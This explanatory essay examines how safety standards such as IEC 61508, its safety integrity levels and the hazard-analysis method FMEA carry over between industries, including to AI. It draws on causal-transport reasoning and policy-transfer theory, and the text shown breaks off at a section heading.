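# How safety standards move between industries, and when they fail in the new one

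## What a safety standard is and what borrowing one assumes

A safety standard is a published set of requirements for designing, building or running something so that it does not hurt people. Many standards, along with the methods and habits that surround them, began in one industry (the source industry) and spread to others (the receiving industries), which hoped to learn in a few years what the source industry had learned from decades of accidents. This borrowing sometimes fails. For example, engineers have long relied on failure modes and effects analysis, in which they go through a machine part by part and ask how each part can break and what would follow. The method works well for hardware because parts fail at rates engineers can measure. When AI researchers took it up, Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, judged it unsuitable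 because a machine-learning model goes wrong through its design and training, not through worn parts.

A borrowed practice depends on facts about the industry it came from. Often nobody there wrote those facts down, because everyone could take them for granted. People borrowing practices for AI now face the question of which facts still hold, both for narrow systems, which do one fixed task such as detecting pedestrians, and for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks their developers did not specify in advance.

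### The basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, given its surroundings. A wet floor is a hazard in a hospital corridor but not in a locked, empty building. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so the same wet floor carries more risk outside a ward of frail patients than outside a gym. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a reference document for people who write standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk (cited in Zhao, 2026, *此安全非彼安全*). Somebody has to judge how much risk people should bear, and industries judge this differently.

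Safety in this sense is different from working as intended. Khlaaf gives the example of a driverless car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. The corresponding safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to speed up, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could always reach the correct lane in time and still be dangerous. Safety also differs from security. Zhao passes on the rule that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. A security problem can become a safety problem, as when an attacker disables a train's brakes.

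A safety function is something a system does specifically to prevent or limit a hazard. A kettle is made to boil water, but its cut-out performs a safety function by switching it off when it has boiled dry. On a chemical plant, a safety function might be shutting a valve when the pressure is too high.

Safety functions can fail in two ways. A light bulb burning out is a random failure. Nobody can predict when a particular bulb will fail, but a manufacturer who tests ten thousand can state the failure rate, and a householder can keep a spare. A systematic failure comes from a mistake somebody built in, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. A calendar program that mishandles 29 February, for example, can run correctly for years and then fail on every phone on the same day, so a spare copy doesn't help. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic systems, only a change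 to the design, the documentation or something similar can remove a systematic failure.

Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic, meaning they come from mistakes in how it was designed or built. Khlaaf explains that software engineers therefore rely on rigorous development, whereas hardware engineers can measure how often parts break down. Rigorous development is less effective for machine learning because developers design how a model learns, but not what it learns.

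Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A house survey is a familiar example. The surveyor does not change the roof, but gives the buyer better grounds for trusting it or for deciding not to buy. Testing, audits, certification and safety cases are all forms of assurance. A safety case is a structured argument with evidence for each claim.

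### What moves between industries

Industries borrow four kinds of things from each other, and some transfer better than others. A method is a procedure for finding or controlling hazards, such as analysing a machine part by part. A written standard specifies what an organisation must do and what evidence it must produce. An institution is a body with staff and powers, such as a regulator, an accident investigator, or an office that collects confidential reports of near misses. A habit of work is what people do without looking it up, such as a co-pilot's readiness to contradict the captain.

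Anyone can quickly buy a copy of a standard, but setting up an institution requires a law and a budget, and forming a habit takes years of training. An industry can therefore easily acquire the document without the habit. For example, any hospital can print a surgical checklist, but the idea came from aircraft cockpits where crews had practised speaking up.

The main borrowings, in order of date:

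- 1992: Britain required offshore oil operators to write safety cases, already familiar in nuclear power.
- 1995: US regulators told seafood processors to use a hazard analysis method first developed for astronauts' food.
- 1998–2011: Committees adapted IEC 61508, a general standard with roots in process-plant controls, for trains and cars.
- 2002: US veterans' hospitals published their own version of failure modes and effects analysis.
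- 2008: The World Health Organization launched a surgical checklist on the model of the cockpit.
- 2023: Anthropic, an AI company, modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels of laboratories.
- 2024: Researchers proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models.
- 2024: The European Union's AI Act extended the approach of its product-safety law to AI.
- 2024: ISO/PAS 8800 carried car safety standards over to machine learning in road vehicles.

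### Three ways a transfer can break

Some practices cannot be applied because they need an input that the receiving industry cannot supply. For example, calculating how often a safety function will fail requires failure rates, and Khlaaf points out that nobody has them for the novel failures of machine-learning models. The same is true of several techniques that give software engineers confidence in ordinary code, such as formal verification, which mathematically checks a program against its specification. In 2023, Khlaaf found that equivalents for trained models were either missing or still in development.

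Other practices are easy to introduce, but staff fill in the form, hold the meeting and still have as many accidents as before. *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, a 1977 paper by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, describes how this can happen. An organisation can keep the support of outsiders by adopting the structures they expect. Where those structures interfere with daily work, it lets staff complete the paperwork for outsiders and carry on working as they did. An operating theatre team would be doing this if it ticked every box on its checklist after the patient had left.

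The worst result is a practice that produces more confidence than the evidence supports. Khlaaf gives the example of "red teaming", which in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers took the term to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model. A customer who knows the older meaning may believe the developer is ready for an attack, though nobody tested that. Unlike an empty ritual, false confidence can increase the danger. A regulator who trusts the new safeguard may permit a bigger plant, or let the operator drop an older safeguard that worked.

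If a method can't be applied in the new industry, people discover this within the first week of trying to use it. A method that can be applied but doesn't improve safety is harder to detect, because someone has to compare the number of accidents before and after it was adopted. Where accidents are rare, people can keep trusting such a method without evidence until an accident happens.

### Supporting conditions

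Whether a safety practice works in a new industry depends on the conditions it operated under in the original one. *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, gives a detailed account of this, with its main examples drawn from schools and child nutrition.

A randomised trial that began in Tennessee in 1985 found that young pupils did better in smaller classes. California, which ranked last among 39 states in a 1994 national assessment, halved class sizes across the state within a year, at a cost that rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. By 2002, according to Bassey (2013), in *Book Review*, evaluators had found no conclusive link between the smaller classes and achievement. Tennessee had run its trial only in schools with spare rooms, and had enough qualified teachers. California quickly hired 12,000 more teachers, many of them unqualified, and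 took rooms from special-needs teaching, music and child care. Its policy was so large and so fast that it ran short of the rooms and qualified teachers that had made smaller classes work in Tennessee. A safety rule that needs scarce inspectors could run into the same problem.

The other case is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which gave poor mothers food, or money for food, and lessons on how to use it. Children's nutrition improved there, but the same programme achieved almost nothing in Bangladesh. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) attributes the difference to who runs the household. The mother runs it in Tamil Nadu, but in Bangladesh the mother-in-law does, and she took charge of the food without having had the lessons.

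Cartwright and Hardie use the terms "support factors" and "helping factors" for what has to be present. The equivalent for a safety practice is a supporting condition: a feature of the source industry without which the practice would not have had its effect there. Cartwright, in *Evidence*, a volume that reprints the book's theoretical chapter, expresses the idea as an equation. In its simplest form, the outcome y at site i is

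y(i) = a₁ + a₂y₀(i) + a₃b(i)x(i) + a₄z(i)

Here x is the practice, y₀ is the level the site started from, z is everything else that separately affects the outcome, and b is the supporting conditions. The a's are constants. Because b multiplies x, adopting the practice adds nothing where b is zero, however faithfully the site follows it. A trial that compares adopters with non-adopters measures a₃ times the average of b among the sites in the trial, so its result depends on those sites as well as on the practice.

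A borrower who expects the same size of effect therefore needs the practice to play the same causal role in the new place, which teaching mothers did not do in Bangladesh, and the supporting conditions to have the same average there. A borrower who would settle for some benefit needs less. Cartwright argues in *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) that the practice must be able to play the same role in both places, and that at least some individuals in the new one must have the complete set of conditions. The set must be complete because the conditions work together, and three out of four may produce nothing. Cartwright and Hardie make a similar point about evidence, that nine true premises and one false one give a conclusion no support, rather than making it 90 per cent probable.

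Finding the conditions takes effort, since the source industry may never have noticed them. Hardie and Cartwright suggest tracing how the practice produced its effect and asking what it needed to do so. They also suggest describing the practice more generally, so that "teach the mother" becomes "teach whoever is in charge of the food", which in Bangladesh means the mother-in-law. They also suggest a premortem, in which planners imagine that the scheme has failed and ask how.

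### Predicting the effect in a new setting

A formula from the study of causal inference turns this reasoning into a forecast. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works differently at different ages, the Los Angeles average is the wrong forecast for New York. The remedy is to take the result for each age group from Los Angeles and average those results again, using New York's mix of ages:

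P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here z is a person's type, in this case their age group. P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of outcome y in Los Angeles when experimenters give treatment x to people of type z. P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers of that type, and Σ means adding up over all the types. For a safety practice, sites take the place of people. The effect in the receiving industry is the average of the effects within each type of site, weighted by how common each type is in that industry.

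How well a safety practice works in an industry can depend heavily on its mix of sites. Suppose a practice halves deaths at sites where junior staff speak up about mistakes, and has no effect at sites where they keep quiet. All sites start with the same risk. In the source industry, juniors speak up at 80 per cent of sites, so the practice cuts deaths by 0.8 × 50, or 40 per cent. In the receiving industry, they speak up at 20 per cent of sites, so it cuts deaths by 0.2 × 50, or 10 per cent. If the receiving industry had 1,000 deaths a year, managers who had read the original study would expect the practice to reduce them to 600, but there would still be 900, even if every site carried it out properly.

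The equal starting risk matters because the formula averages rates of harm, and percentage cuts average in the same way only when every type of site starts from the same rate. Suppose the quiet sites in the receiving industry start out twice as deadly, which is plausible if silence lets mistakes go uncaught. They then account for 16 of every 18 deaths. The practice prevents one of the other two, so the overall cut shrinks to about 5.6 per cent.

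The result also depends on choosing the right types. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers learn languages younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills will tend to differ in age, and so will respond differently. Sorting people by skill then gives the wrong answer. A safety researcher would make the same mistake by sorting sites by whether they have a written policy on speaking up, because the policy might come with years of training in the source industry but only a memo in the receiving one.

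The practice can also change z. If adopting it encourages juniors to speak up, the simple formula no longer applies and 10 per cent is too low a forecast. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a related problem in medicine with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome doctors care about. Once researchers declare cholesterol a good predictor of heart disease, companies rush to sell substances that lower cholesterol, and the conditions behind the original finding change. Checklist completion can become unreliable in a similar way, because staff under pressure to raise the figure can complete checklists without doing the checks.

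If every mechanism might differ between the two places, nothing carries over and the borrower has to start from scratch. Most borrowing is less extreme than that, which is why the assumptions need to be stated. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

### Why organisations borrow anyway

Organisations adopt practices without anything like this evidence, and they need not be foolish to do so. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field grow alike under three pressures: coercion by those they depend on, the shared norms of their professions, and imitation. Organisations imitate others when success is "either ambiguous or unpredictable", as Powell (2023) summarised the argument in *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Protection against rare disasters fits that description closely. A company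 that has gone ten years without a catastrophe cannot easily tell whether its precautions worked or it was lucky, so it looks at what respected peers do.

Consultants speed up the process. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells DiMaggio and Powell's story of WNET, a New York public television station that faced deep budget cuts. Its consultants proposed a more top-down structure to make it seem modern, and the station came to look like any other broadcaster. The theory explains the spread of both good and bad practices, so a practice isn't shown to be bad just because a company copied it. Powell lists, as one of the gaps in his paper with DiMaggio, the question of when a practice spreads without becoming established, which a safety regulator would most want answered.

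In 2000, the political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh distinguished three ways that copying another government's policy goes wrong. In uninformed transfer, the borrower knows too little about how the policy worked where it originated. In incomplete transfer, the borrower leaves out an element that made it succeed. In inappropriate transfer, the borrower pays too little attention to differences between the two settings. Stone (2003) adds that a transfer can be voluntary, coerced or a mixture. Coercion matters for safety because a borrower under orders has less reason to ask whether the practice suits it.

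Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, question whether policy transfer is distinct from ordinary policy-making. They also object that Dolowitz and Marsh's categories redescribe failure without independently explaining it. The objection is fair, because a critic can say after any failure that something was missing. The categories become useful when somebody identifies the missing element before the practice moves, and a list of supporting conditions makes that possible.

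Despite all this, there is a case for borrowing early, because people die while an industry gathers its own evidence. In the invented industry with 1,000 deaths a year, spending five years on a new trial of a practice that would have cut deaths by only 10 per cent means 500 deaths that the practice would have prevented. Waiting is worse for disasters that happen once in several decades, because the evidence would consist of disasters. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula also supports borrowing. Where its assumptions hold, the Los Angeles trial and a count of New Yorkers' ages can replace a second trial, and a receiving industry that can survey how many of its sites have the supporting conditions can forecast the practice's effect without a new trial.

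How much evidence a practice needs before adoption depends on what happens if it fails. An inexpensive addition to existing safeguards can be adopted on thin evidence, because the main loss if it fails is time and attention, though these are taken from other uses, as California's loss of music rooms shows. A practice that replaces an older safeguard, or that is used to justify running something more dangerous, needs evidence before it is adopted.

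## Safety integrity levels and the standards derived from IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition between 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010. Its best-known feature is the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be.

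IEC 61508 is intended both to help committees write standards for their own industries and to serve industries that have no such standard (IEC, 2010). Committees have produced versions for process plants, machinery, railways, nuclear power stations and, as ISO 26262, cars.

### The plant behind the standard

In the 1980s, refineries and chemical works began replacing relays with programmable controllers. An engineer can trace a relay circuit by eye and work out how it might fail, which is much harder with a computer program. According to an article by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in the ILO Encyclopaedia, the aim of the draft standard was to make it safe to automate plant and equipment. Until then, safety engineers had generally tried to find everything that could go dangerously wrong and fix it. The committee drafting it chose instead to estimate the risk and reduce it until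 it was tolerable.

The committee had in mind an arrangement like the one around a reactor vessel in a chemical works. The vessel is the "equipment under control", and an ordinary control system adjusts its valves to keep the pressure steady. A separate protective system, with its own pressure sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve, may do nothing for years. If the pressure passes a limit, the protective system closes its valve and the reaction dies down. The plant is then in a safe state, a condition in which the hazard has gone and the plant can remain. HSE's *Control systems* uses the same idea to define safety-related devices as those that significantly reduce the risk of a hazard or that the equipment needs to reach or stay in a safe state.

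Fowler (2022) stresses in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* that the calculation starts from the equipment and its control system without any protection. The equipment is inherently hazardous, and the safety functions exist to reduce that risk to a tolerable level.

This approach is practical in a chemical works because the plant meets what the previous section called the standard's supporting conditions. Engineers can estimate how often the vessel would burst without protection. The protective system is separate, so it keeps working when the ordinary controller fails. It has only one simple task, because the plant has a safe state to go to. Plants also have decades of records on how often the system's valves, sensors and relays break.

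### How to calculate a safety integrity level

The standard has one scale for functions that operate rarely, no more than about once a year, and another for functions that operate often or continuously. Fowler gives both:

| SIL | Probability of a dangerous failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
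| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two scales match if the function is needed once a year and the year's 8,760 hours are rounded to 10,000. A SIL 4 function that works continuously may fail dangerously only once in roughly 11,000 to 114,000 years.

Suppose the reactor vessel would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years. The protective system must reduce the risk by a factor of

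(1/10) ÷ (1/5,000) = 500

The function may therefore fail on no more than one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002, which falls in the SIL 2 band. The band is less precise than the target. A function with a failure probability of 0.008 would also be within SIL 2, but the vessel would burst once in 1,250 years, four times as often as the plant can tolerate.

Engineers can check the hardware against this target. A shut-off valve can jam open without anybody noticing until the next test, and on average it will have been jammed for half the time between tests. If λ is the rate at which the valve jams and T is the time between tests, the probability of finding it jammed on demand is about

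λT/2

A valve that jams on average once in 250 years (λ = 0.004 per year) and is tested every year has a 0.002 probability of failing on demand, which just meets the target. If the plant tests it only every five years, the probability rises to 0.01 and the function drops to SIL 1.

Adding a second valve in the same pipe helps, because either valve can then stop the flow. If the valves jam independently, the chance of finding both jammed is about (λT)²/3, or 1 in 190,000 with yearly tests. But the same corrosive liquid could jam both, or the same technician could reassemble both wrongly. This is common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for a shared reason. If a tenth of all jams affect both valves, the chance of finding both jammed is about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The second valve then reduces the chance of failure by a factor of 10, rather than the factor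 of about 375 calculated by assuming independence.

A safety function that never breaks down may still provide too little safety. Fowler expresses this as

δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(c) − δR(l)

δR(act) is the actual reduction in risk, δR(max) is the reduction from a function that never fails, δR(c) is the risk from the function acting wrongly, and δR(l) is the risk from it not acting at all. Suppose that airbags that never failed would prevent 30 of every 100 deaths in some group of crashes. If one person dies because an airbag fails to inflate and another because an airbag inflates when there is no crash, the airbags prevent 28 deaths. Perfect reliability would save two more people, but preventing the other 70 deaths would require a different kind of protection. Fowler concludes that studying failures alone can never show whether a whole system is tolerably safe. For the same reason, the 0.002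 in the reactor example has to cover every way the protective system can let the vessel burst, including when it works as designed but is too slow.

Fowler points out that a SIL applies to a safety function, not to a system or component. A manufacturer who advertises a "SIL 3 valve" can only mean that the valve is suitable for use in a SIL 3 function. The buyer still has to choose the sensor, the logic and the time between tests, and any of these can reduce the function to a lower SIL.

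### From failure rates to software

The logic unit in the protective system runs software, which has no equivalent of a valve's jamming rate. Under IEC 61508, engineers therefore calculate failure rates for hardware, but for software they work through tables of techniques that become stricter as the SIL rises. For example, the second edition "recommends" at SIL 1 that tests run every statement in the program, and "highly recommends" it from SIL 2. From SIL 3 it also highly recommends that tests take every branch, meaning both outcomes of every yes-or-no decision. At SIL 4 it highly recommends showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique must justify this to their assessor.

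The phrase "safety integrity level" began partly as a label for a set of software development methods. IEC 61508 extended it to cover failure rates, so one number now stands for both the methods and the failure rate. The safety consultant Felix Redmill objected in 2000 that nobody had measured a link between the two, and John McDermid and David Pumfrey of the University of York made the same objection in 2001. A team that follows the SIL 3 tables does more work than one that follows the SIL 2 tables, but nobody has shown that its software fails a tenth as often. Some of the techniques may not help at all. Fenton and Neil, in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, complain that many standards recommend or require techniques that nobody has shown to be practical and effective.

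For the reactor, the engineers calculate a failure probability of 0.002 from the hardware alone, follow the SIL 2 tables for the software, and report a SIL 2 function. If software faults make the function fail on one demand in a hundred, the true probability is about 0.012 and the function belongs in SIL 1, but the paperwork would not show this.

The calculation also omits design mistakes in hardware. The software engineer Martyn Thomas raised this in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Olwen (2020). The safety researcher Peter Ladkin replied, in a message that appears in *What do we know about software reliability?*, that the committee had deliberately left out probabilities for systematic failures. Instead, the standard gives each component a "systematic capability", a grade with no probability attached, which depends on how many of the listed techniques its developers used. A component needs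 at least grade 3 to be used for a SIL 3 function. Ladkin called the general idea "sort of right", giving the example of developers who make thorough use of SPARK, a programming language that lets tools prove that certain kinds of error are absent.

The defenders argue that when nobody can calculate a number, leaving it out is better than inventing one. Aircraft engineers came to a similar view. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, offers no guidance on predicting software reliability because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in Tudor, 2013, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*). This defence is weakened by the SIL tables, which still list the techniques beside the failure rates, so customers naturally assume that using the techniques achieves those rates.

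Defenders can also point to how the equipment performed in service. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, argues that a failure can be systematic and still have a rate. To a user who doesn't know that a calendar program mishandles 29 February, the failure is about as unexpected as a broken part. Nobody can predict the rate, but people can measure it by counting failures once enough equipment is in service.

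Short estimated the total operating hours of railway signalling equipment that its makers claim meets SIL 4. The total covers four types of interlocking, which stop signallers from setting conflicting routes, and the on-board units of Europe's standard train-control system. Using suppliers' figures and some cautious assumptions, he arrived at about 710 million hours. He found no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment. Since zero accidents in the past doesn't mean zero in future, he calculated the rate as if there had been one. This gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, near the safer end of the SIL 4 band.

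This is the best evidence the defenders have, but it measures accidents, while the SIL bands refer to dangerous failures. A dangerous failure doesn't always cause an accident, since a signal can wrongly show green when no train is near. Short had heard first-hand accounts of two or three dangerous failures, one of them during testing before the equipment entered service, and he found almost no published data on others. If one dangerous failure in 10 led to an accident, his figure would allow 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, in the SIL 3 band. If one in 100 did, it would allow a rate in the SIL 2 band.

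Short looked only at SIL 4 equipment, so his data cannot show that the SIL 4 techniques produce better software than the SIL 2 ones. Some of the interlockings are older than the standards, but he includes them because, he argues, the standards codified what good railway engineers already did. If he is right, the record is evidence of the engineers' skill, and an industry that adopts the standards without such engineers has less reason to expect the same result.

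### What other industries kept and changed

The industries that adapted IEC 61508 differed in how they handled its grades and numbers. Medical device software has its own standard and is included for contrast.

| Standard | Industry | Grades | Failure-rate bands tied to the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Process plants | SIL 1 to 4 | On demand and per hour |
| IEC 62061 | Machinery | SIL 1 to 3 | Per hour |
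| EN 50126, 50128 and 50129 | Railways | SIL 1 to 4 | Per hour |
| IEC 61513 | Nuclear instrumentation | Categories A to C for functions, classes 1 to 3 for systems | None |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Classes A to C | None |

IEC 61511 departs least from IEC 61508, since it applies to the kind of plant the original committee had in mind. Its main contribution is a division of work in which companies that make sensors and logic units follow IEC 61508, and the engineers who assemble them into a protective system follow IEC 61511. Those engineers mostly program in restricted languages, such as diagrams of ready-made blocks, which leave less room for mistakes. IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment, as current.

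Machinery needed a different measure because its safety functions are in constant use. A light curtain in front of a metal press stops the press whenever a hand crosses the beam, perhaps hundreds of times a day, so IEC 62061 uses dangerous failures per hour as its measure. Its highest level is SIL 3, because a press endangers one or two people, while an exploding refinery endangers a town. According to IEC (2026), the current version specifies how independent the people who check the software must be.

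Railway signalling also works continuously, and it has a safe state, in which the signals turn red and the trains stop. Stopping is not always safe, for instance if a train is on fire in a tunnel. The railway committees added a requirement for a safety case and kept the separation between numerical targets and prescribed techniques. Short quotes the rule in EN 50126 that "only random failures are considered" when engineers check the numerical target. He also notes that EN 50128 prescribes the same software techniques for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and the same for SIL 1 as for SIL 2. The target failure rates for SIL 3 and SIL 4 differ by a factor of ten, so the techniques cannot account for the difference. EN 50716, published in 2023, supersedes EN 50128.

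Nuclear engineers adopted the standard's framework of steps, from analysing hazards to retiring the equipment, but not its SILs. They had their own standard for safety software from 1986, and they grade each function by its importance to the safety of the reactor. They rely heavily on design rules, such as the rule that no single failure may disable a protective function, and on looking for common-cause failures. Their safe state is also harder to maintain, because the fuel goes on producing heat after a reactor shuts down and the pumps have to keep running. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but melted down after the tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems.

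IEC 62304, the medical standard, grades software by the harm it could do. Class A software cannot injure anyone, class B software could cause a minor injury, and class C software could kill or seriously injure someone. The higher the class, the more the manufacturer must do and document. When manufacturers assign the class, they must assume that the software will fail rather than estimate how often. If the software in an infusion pump could deliver a fatal dose, it belongs in class C, but a separate mechanical limit on the flow can justify a lower class.

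This avoids the problem of the missing link between techniques and failure rates, because it specifies no rate. But a hospital comparing two class C pumps can't tell from the class which is more likely to fail, and a manufacturer has no target rate that would show if its software is worse than expected.

### Air traffic control

Air traffic control is a harder case than any of these. Derek Fowler argued in 2000 that it doesn't fit the model of a hazardous plant with a protective system beside it. A chemical works exists to make chemicals and has a protective system added to it, whereas air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, so the service itself provides the safety, with no separate protective layer behind it. Switching the service off wouldn't make the situation safe either, because nobody would be keeping apart the aircraft already in the air.

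Air traffic controllers can limit new traffic, which is the closest they have to a safe state. On 28 August 2023, a British flight-planning computer could not process one unusual flight plan and shut itself down. Its backup received the same plan and also shut down, as expected with a systematic failure. Staff entered plans by hand and reduced the flow of aircraft. This kept people safe because controllers could still see and talk to the aircraft already flying, but it disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys.

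Airliners carry devices that warn pilots of a collision and tell them to climb or descend. These devices add a layer of protection and have prevented accidents, but they are not independent of air traffic controllers in the way that a shut-off valve is independent of a pressure controller. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, a controller told one crew to descend while their device told them to climb. They obeyed the controller, the other crew obeyed their own device's instruction to descend, and 71 people died in the collision.

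In air traffic control, people also do much of the work that equipment does in a chemical plant. ARIBA (1999), a project for the European Commission, concluded that responsibility for safety ends up with controllers and pilots. IEC 61508 allows a person to be part of a safety-related system but, as Fowler notes, does not cover human factors in any detail. An engineer could therefore give a radar display a SIL without assessing the controller who reads it. EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, later set its own rules for software in *ESARR 6 Software in ATM Systems* (2003).

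By 2022, Fowler had found a way to apply the standard to air traffic control. Its definition of equipment under control is broad enough to include the flow of aircraft through a piece of airspace. The traffic is then the source of risk, as the reactor vessel was, and air traffic control reduces that risk. This is Hardie and Cartwright's remedy of describing a practice more generally. "Protect the plant" becomes "reduce the risk from whatever is hazardous", and a separate box with a shut-off valve is no longer needed.

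On this reading, the people who borrowed the standard share some of the blame with the standard itself. In 2015, Fowler compared railway and air traffic practice with the principles of IEC 61508 and called some of it "wholly inadequate", because engineers concentrated on how reliable their systems were and neglected how much risk those systems removed. Dolowitz and Marsh would call this an incomplete transfer, since the industry took the failure targets without the reasoning behind them. An air traffic system could meet every reliability target and still be unsafe if, even with everything working, controllers had more aircraft than they could keep apart. Fowler, Pierce and Perrin's *2020 Foresight* describes a fuller approach to safety assessment, which EUROCONTROL has applied to several projects.

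The new definition is harder to apply to air traffic control than to the reactor. The reactor calculation began with a vessel that would burst once in 10 years without protection, but nobody knows how often airliners would collide without air traffic control. Aircraft move in three dimensions, so most of those on conflicting paths would miss each other by luck. Fowler accepts that the unprotected risk can be hard to estimate, especially in transport, and notes that the standard allows other ways of setting a target. But an engineer who uses one of these can no longer start from the unprotected risk, the step that made the reactor example so simple.

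### The third edition

A third edition of IEC 61508 was close to publication in early December 2026. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, reported that a first draft had been released for comment and predicted that parts of it would make some people "very unhappy". National committees voted on a later draft in 2025. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), which still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

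The new edition keeps the basic approach to software. The draft still includes the guide to selecting techniques (IEC, 2025). IEC (2026) reports that the final text distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function needs and the systematic capability that a component has achieved, which should make the term "SIL 3 valve" harder to misunderstand. It also lists new requirements for repeating tests after a software change. Neither change supplies the measured link that Redmill, McDermid and Pumfrey found missing. The scope mentions human factors, but the requirements on them apply only to hazard and risk analysis, so an air traffic engineer will still need other guidance on human factors.

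The edition also states for the first time how far the standard applies to AI. It uses three classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review using existing safety standards. Class II is AI for which those standards are not enough but other suitable methods exist. Class III is AI for which nobody has yet identified adequate methods. According to the draft in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard applies to class I, and to class II in combination with extra requirements from another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, engineers can still apply SILs to the hardware, but the draft gives them no way to apply the standard to the software it runs.

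## Hazard analysis methods in software, hospitals and farms

Before engineers can decide how dependable a safety function must be, they need to know which hazards it should prevent. In the reactor example, someone first had to realise that the vessel could burst. Hazard analysis is an organised search for such hazards. Most of its methods consist of questions that a team works through in meetings, so any industry can start using them without buying equipment.

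Each hazard analysis method relies on something its first users already had. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) needs a list of parts and some idea of how often they break. HAZOP, from the chemical industry, needs a written design. HACCP, from food processing, needs a step that reliably removes the hazard. Hospitals, software developers and farms have tried these methods without some of those things.

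### FMEA and its scores

The US military issued a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949 to check the reliability of equipment it was buying. Ford brought the method into car-making in the 1970s, and hospitals began using it in the 1990s.

A team lists the parts of a machine, or the steps of a process, and writes down how each could fail, why, and what would follow. In the usual version, the team then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection score means that staff would probably not notice the failure in time. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

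RPN = S × O × D

The team deals with the highest numbers first. In an example from VMIA, the state government's insurer in Victoria, Australia, a nurse types a dose into an infusion pump. A wrong dose could seriously harm the patient, so its severity is 10. Occurrence scores only 1, and detection scores 3 because the pump's software rejects doses outside a set range. The product is 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, and the recommended action is "None". That is reasonable if the occurrence and detection scores are right, but the software will still accept a wrong dose inside the range.

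Multiplying FMEA scores is a mistake because they are ranks, like finishing places in a race. A hospital scale reproduced in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* gives a severity of 2 to trouble without injury and 3 to a failure that may put someone in hospital, but nobody would call the latter 1.5 times as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe a scale on which an occurrence score of 5 means once every six months and 9 means once every three or four days. A failure scored 9 therefore happens about 50 times as often as one scored 5, though its score is less than twice as high.

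Two failures can therefore have the same risk priority number even when one is far more dangerous. Suppose both would cause a major injury, a severity of 8. The first happens every three or four days (an occurrence score of 9), and staff catch half the cases (a detection score of, say, 5). The second happens every six months (a 5), and staff almost never catch it (a 9).

8 × 9 × 5 = 360

8 × 5 × 9 = 360

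The first failure injures about 52 patients a year and the second about two, but the team would rank them equally.

Small disagreements about scores can also change how failures are ranked. Shebl and colleagues compare a failure scored 3, 8 and 8 with one scored 8, 3 and 8, where the first number is severity. Multiplying the scores gives 192 for both. If somebody raises each severity score by one point, the products become 256 and 216, and the less severe failure ranks higher. Only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000 can occur, so the scale is less precise than it looks.

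### FMEA in hospitals

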